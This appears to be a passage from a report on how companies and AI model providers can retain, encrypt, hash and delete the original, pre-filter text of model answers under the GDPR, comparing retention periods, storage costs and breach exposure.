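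That supports the design above, with some reservations. The guidelines are about blockchains and only partly cover logs that one organization runs for itself, although the EDPB suggests the same safeguards could be useful there. It warns that encrypted data is still personal data and that today's encryption will eventually become breakable, so the company should delete the encrypted text wherever it can and rely on destroying the key only for copies it can't reach. The EDPB also advises against putting even hashed personal data on a blockchain, so anchoring one top hash for the whole day is safer than publishing a hash for every applicant.

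The EDPB is most confident about *perfectly hiding* commitments, which are fingerprints that fit every possible text equally well. An ordinary hash comes close if the random value r is longer than the hash. With a 64-byte r and a 32-byte hash, each guess at the text has about 2^256 values of r that would produce the logged hash. Someone with unlimited computing power could find them all and still not know which guess was right. With a 32-byte r, about 37% of wrong guesses would have no matching value, so that person could rule them out. Nobody can carry out either search today, but the longer r adds only 32 bytes and guards against future computers.

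The same hash can also be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public comment. A timestamping service that receives only a top hash probably holds no personal data. A storage firm that keeps the encrypted texts for the warehouse company holds personal data even without the keys, because the legal test is whether the texts are personal data for its customer. The rules may change, since the EU is considering a new definition of personal data that the EDPB opposes, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*.

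### What six months of originals amounts to

Storage is not the main cost of a long retention period. Take a service that gives a million answers a day, with originals of 4 kilobytes each:

```
1,000,000 answers × 4 kB = 4 GB a day
4 GB × 182.5 days = 730 GB over six months
```

This fits on one ordinary hard drive. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, cloud storage would cost about $15 a month. The encryption keys, at 32 bytes each, would add less than 6 gigabytes.

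The exposure is much larger. The next table shows what the service would hold on any given day, and therefore what a single break-in could reveal, assuming one original in 1,000 contains a private detail that a filter removed from the displayed version.

| Retention period | Data | Originals in the store | Removed private details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 56 GB | 14 million | 14,000 |
| 30 days | 120 GB | 30 million | 30,000 |
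| 30 days, then a random 1% up to six months | 126 GB | 31.5 million | 31,500 |
| Six months | 730 GB | 182.5 million | 182,500 |

Cutting the period from six months to 30 days would save only about $12 a month, but it would also delete more than 150 million originals that could otherwise be stolen. The third policy gives nearly the same protection and keeps 1.5 million older originals for measuring error rates.

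Stored originals can also be exposed without being stolen. In March 2023, a breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes people OpenAI pays to read real chats. A court can also order a company to hand over whatever it has kept.

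### Three ways to set the period

California's police law requires an agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. This lets anyone who can still challenge the report find out what the software wrote. The rule suits text that someone signs and files, but not most chatbot answers, which have no official final version. It can also preserve a draft for decades if the final document is never discarded. The draft's retention period must be tied to the report, not to the camera footage, since some Draft One settings delete the draft when the footage is deleted.

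A fixed term is the easiest rule to automate and check. An auditor can confirm that the store contains everything from the last 90 days and nothing older, so a company can't delete embarrassing records early without being noticed. The term should depend on how late complaints arrive. If 95% of complaints about wrong doses reach the pharmacy within 60 days, a 90-day term would cover nearly all of them, while a one-year term would hold about four times as many originals to cover the last few.

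The third method is to keep originals briefly and extend the period when a dispute arises. It stores the least data about people who will never be in a dispute, and it fits the GDPR best, because an actual claim is a clear reason to refuse erasure. But it works only if the complaint arrives before the original is deleted, and Weber can't complain about a sentence he has never seen. A notice that software edited the assessment would at least tell him there is an original he can ask for.

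A request for access should also extend the retention period. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a person who asked OpenAI for their data in June 2023 and was not satisfied with the reply. OpenAI supplied a copy of the data it held, along with its retention policy, in October 2024, after the regulator intervened. During a wait that long, a company that kept deleting data after six months would lose everything from the time of the request. The software should therefore suspend deletion on the day a request arrives, even if no one has read it yet.

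The company should probably keep the originals of unsigned answers for a fixed term of a few months, extended automatically if there is a complaint, an access request or a reported injury. If the term is extended, the company should destroy the key once the dispute is over. It should keep drafts of signed documents for as long as anyone can realistically challenge the documents.

### When the provider keeps nothing

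Under a zero-retention contract, the model's provider keeps no archive that thieves could steal, contractors could read or courts could demand. Such a contract makes sense for a customer that sends medical or legal text, but someone other than the provider then has to keep the original.

The customer usually keeps the original. If the warehouse company has a zero-retention contract with its model's supplier, it receives the model's text before its own guardrail runs and can store it. But Weber might question the company's edits, so an independent custodian could receive an encrypted copy as the text leaves the model, giving him something to check the company's version against.

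The provider can help without storing the text. It could hash each answer with a random value, sign the hash, send everything to the customer, and delete its own copy. The customer could not then alter the original without detection, but it could still delete an inconvenient answer along with its signature. To expose such deletions, the provider could number its signatures for each customer and keep only the latest number.

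The GDPR still applies to a provider with zero retention. The provider is processing personal data while it handles Weber's assessment on the warehouse company's behalf, even if it could never work out who Weber is. Weber should normally send his requests to the warehouse company, which decided to use the model on his application.

The arrangement doesn't preserve the original when the provider's own filter makes the edit. The customer receives only the filtered answer and the provider erases the rest, so within seconds nobody has the original. The provider could instead encrypt the removed passage, send it to the customer, and give the key to a custodian. The customer couldn't read the passage, and the provider would keep no copy of it. At the end of the retention period, the custodian could delete the passage by destroying the key.
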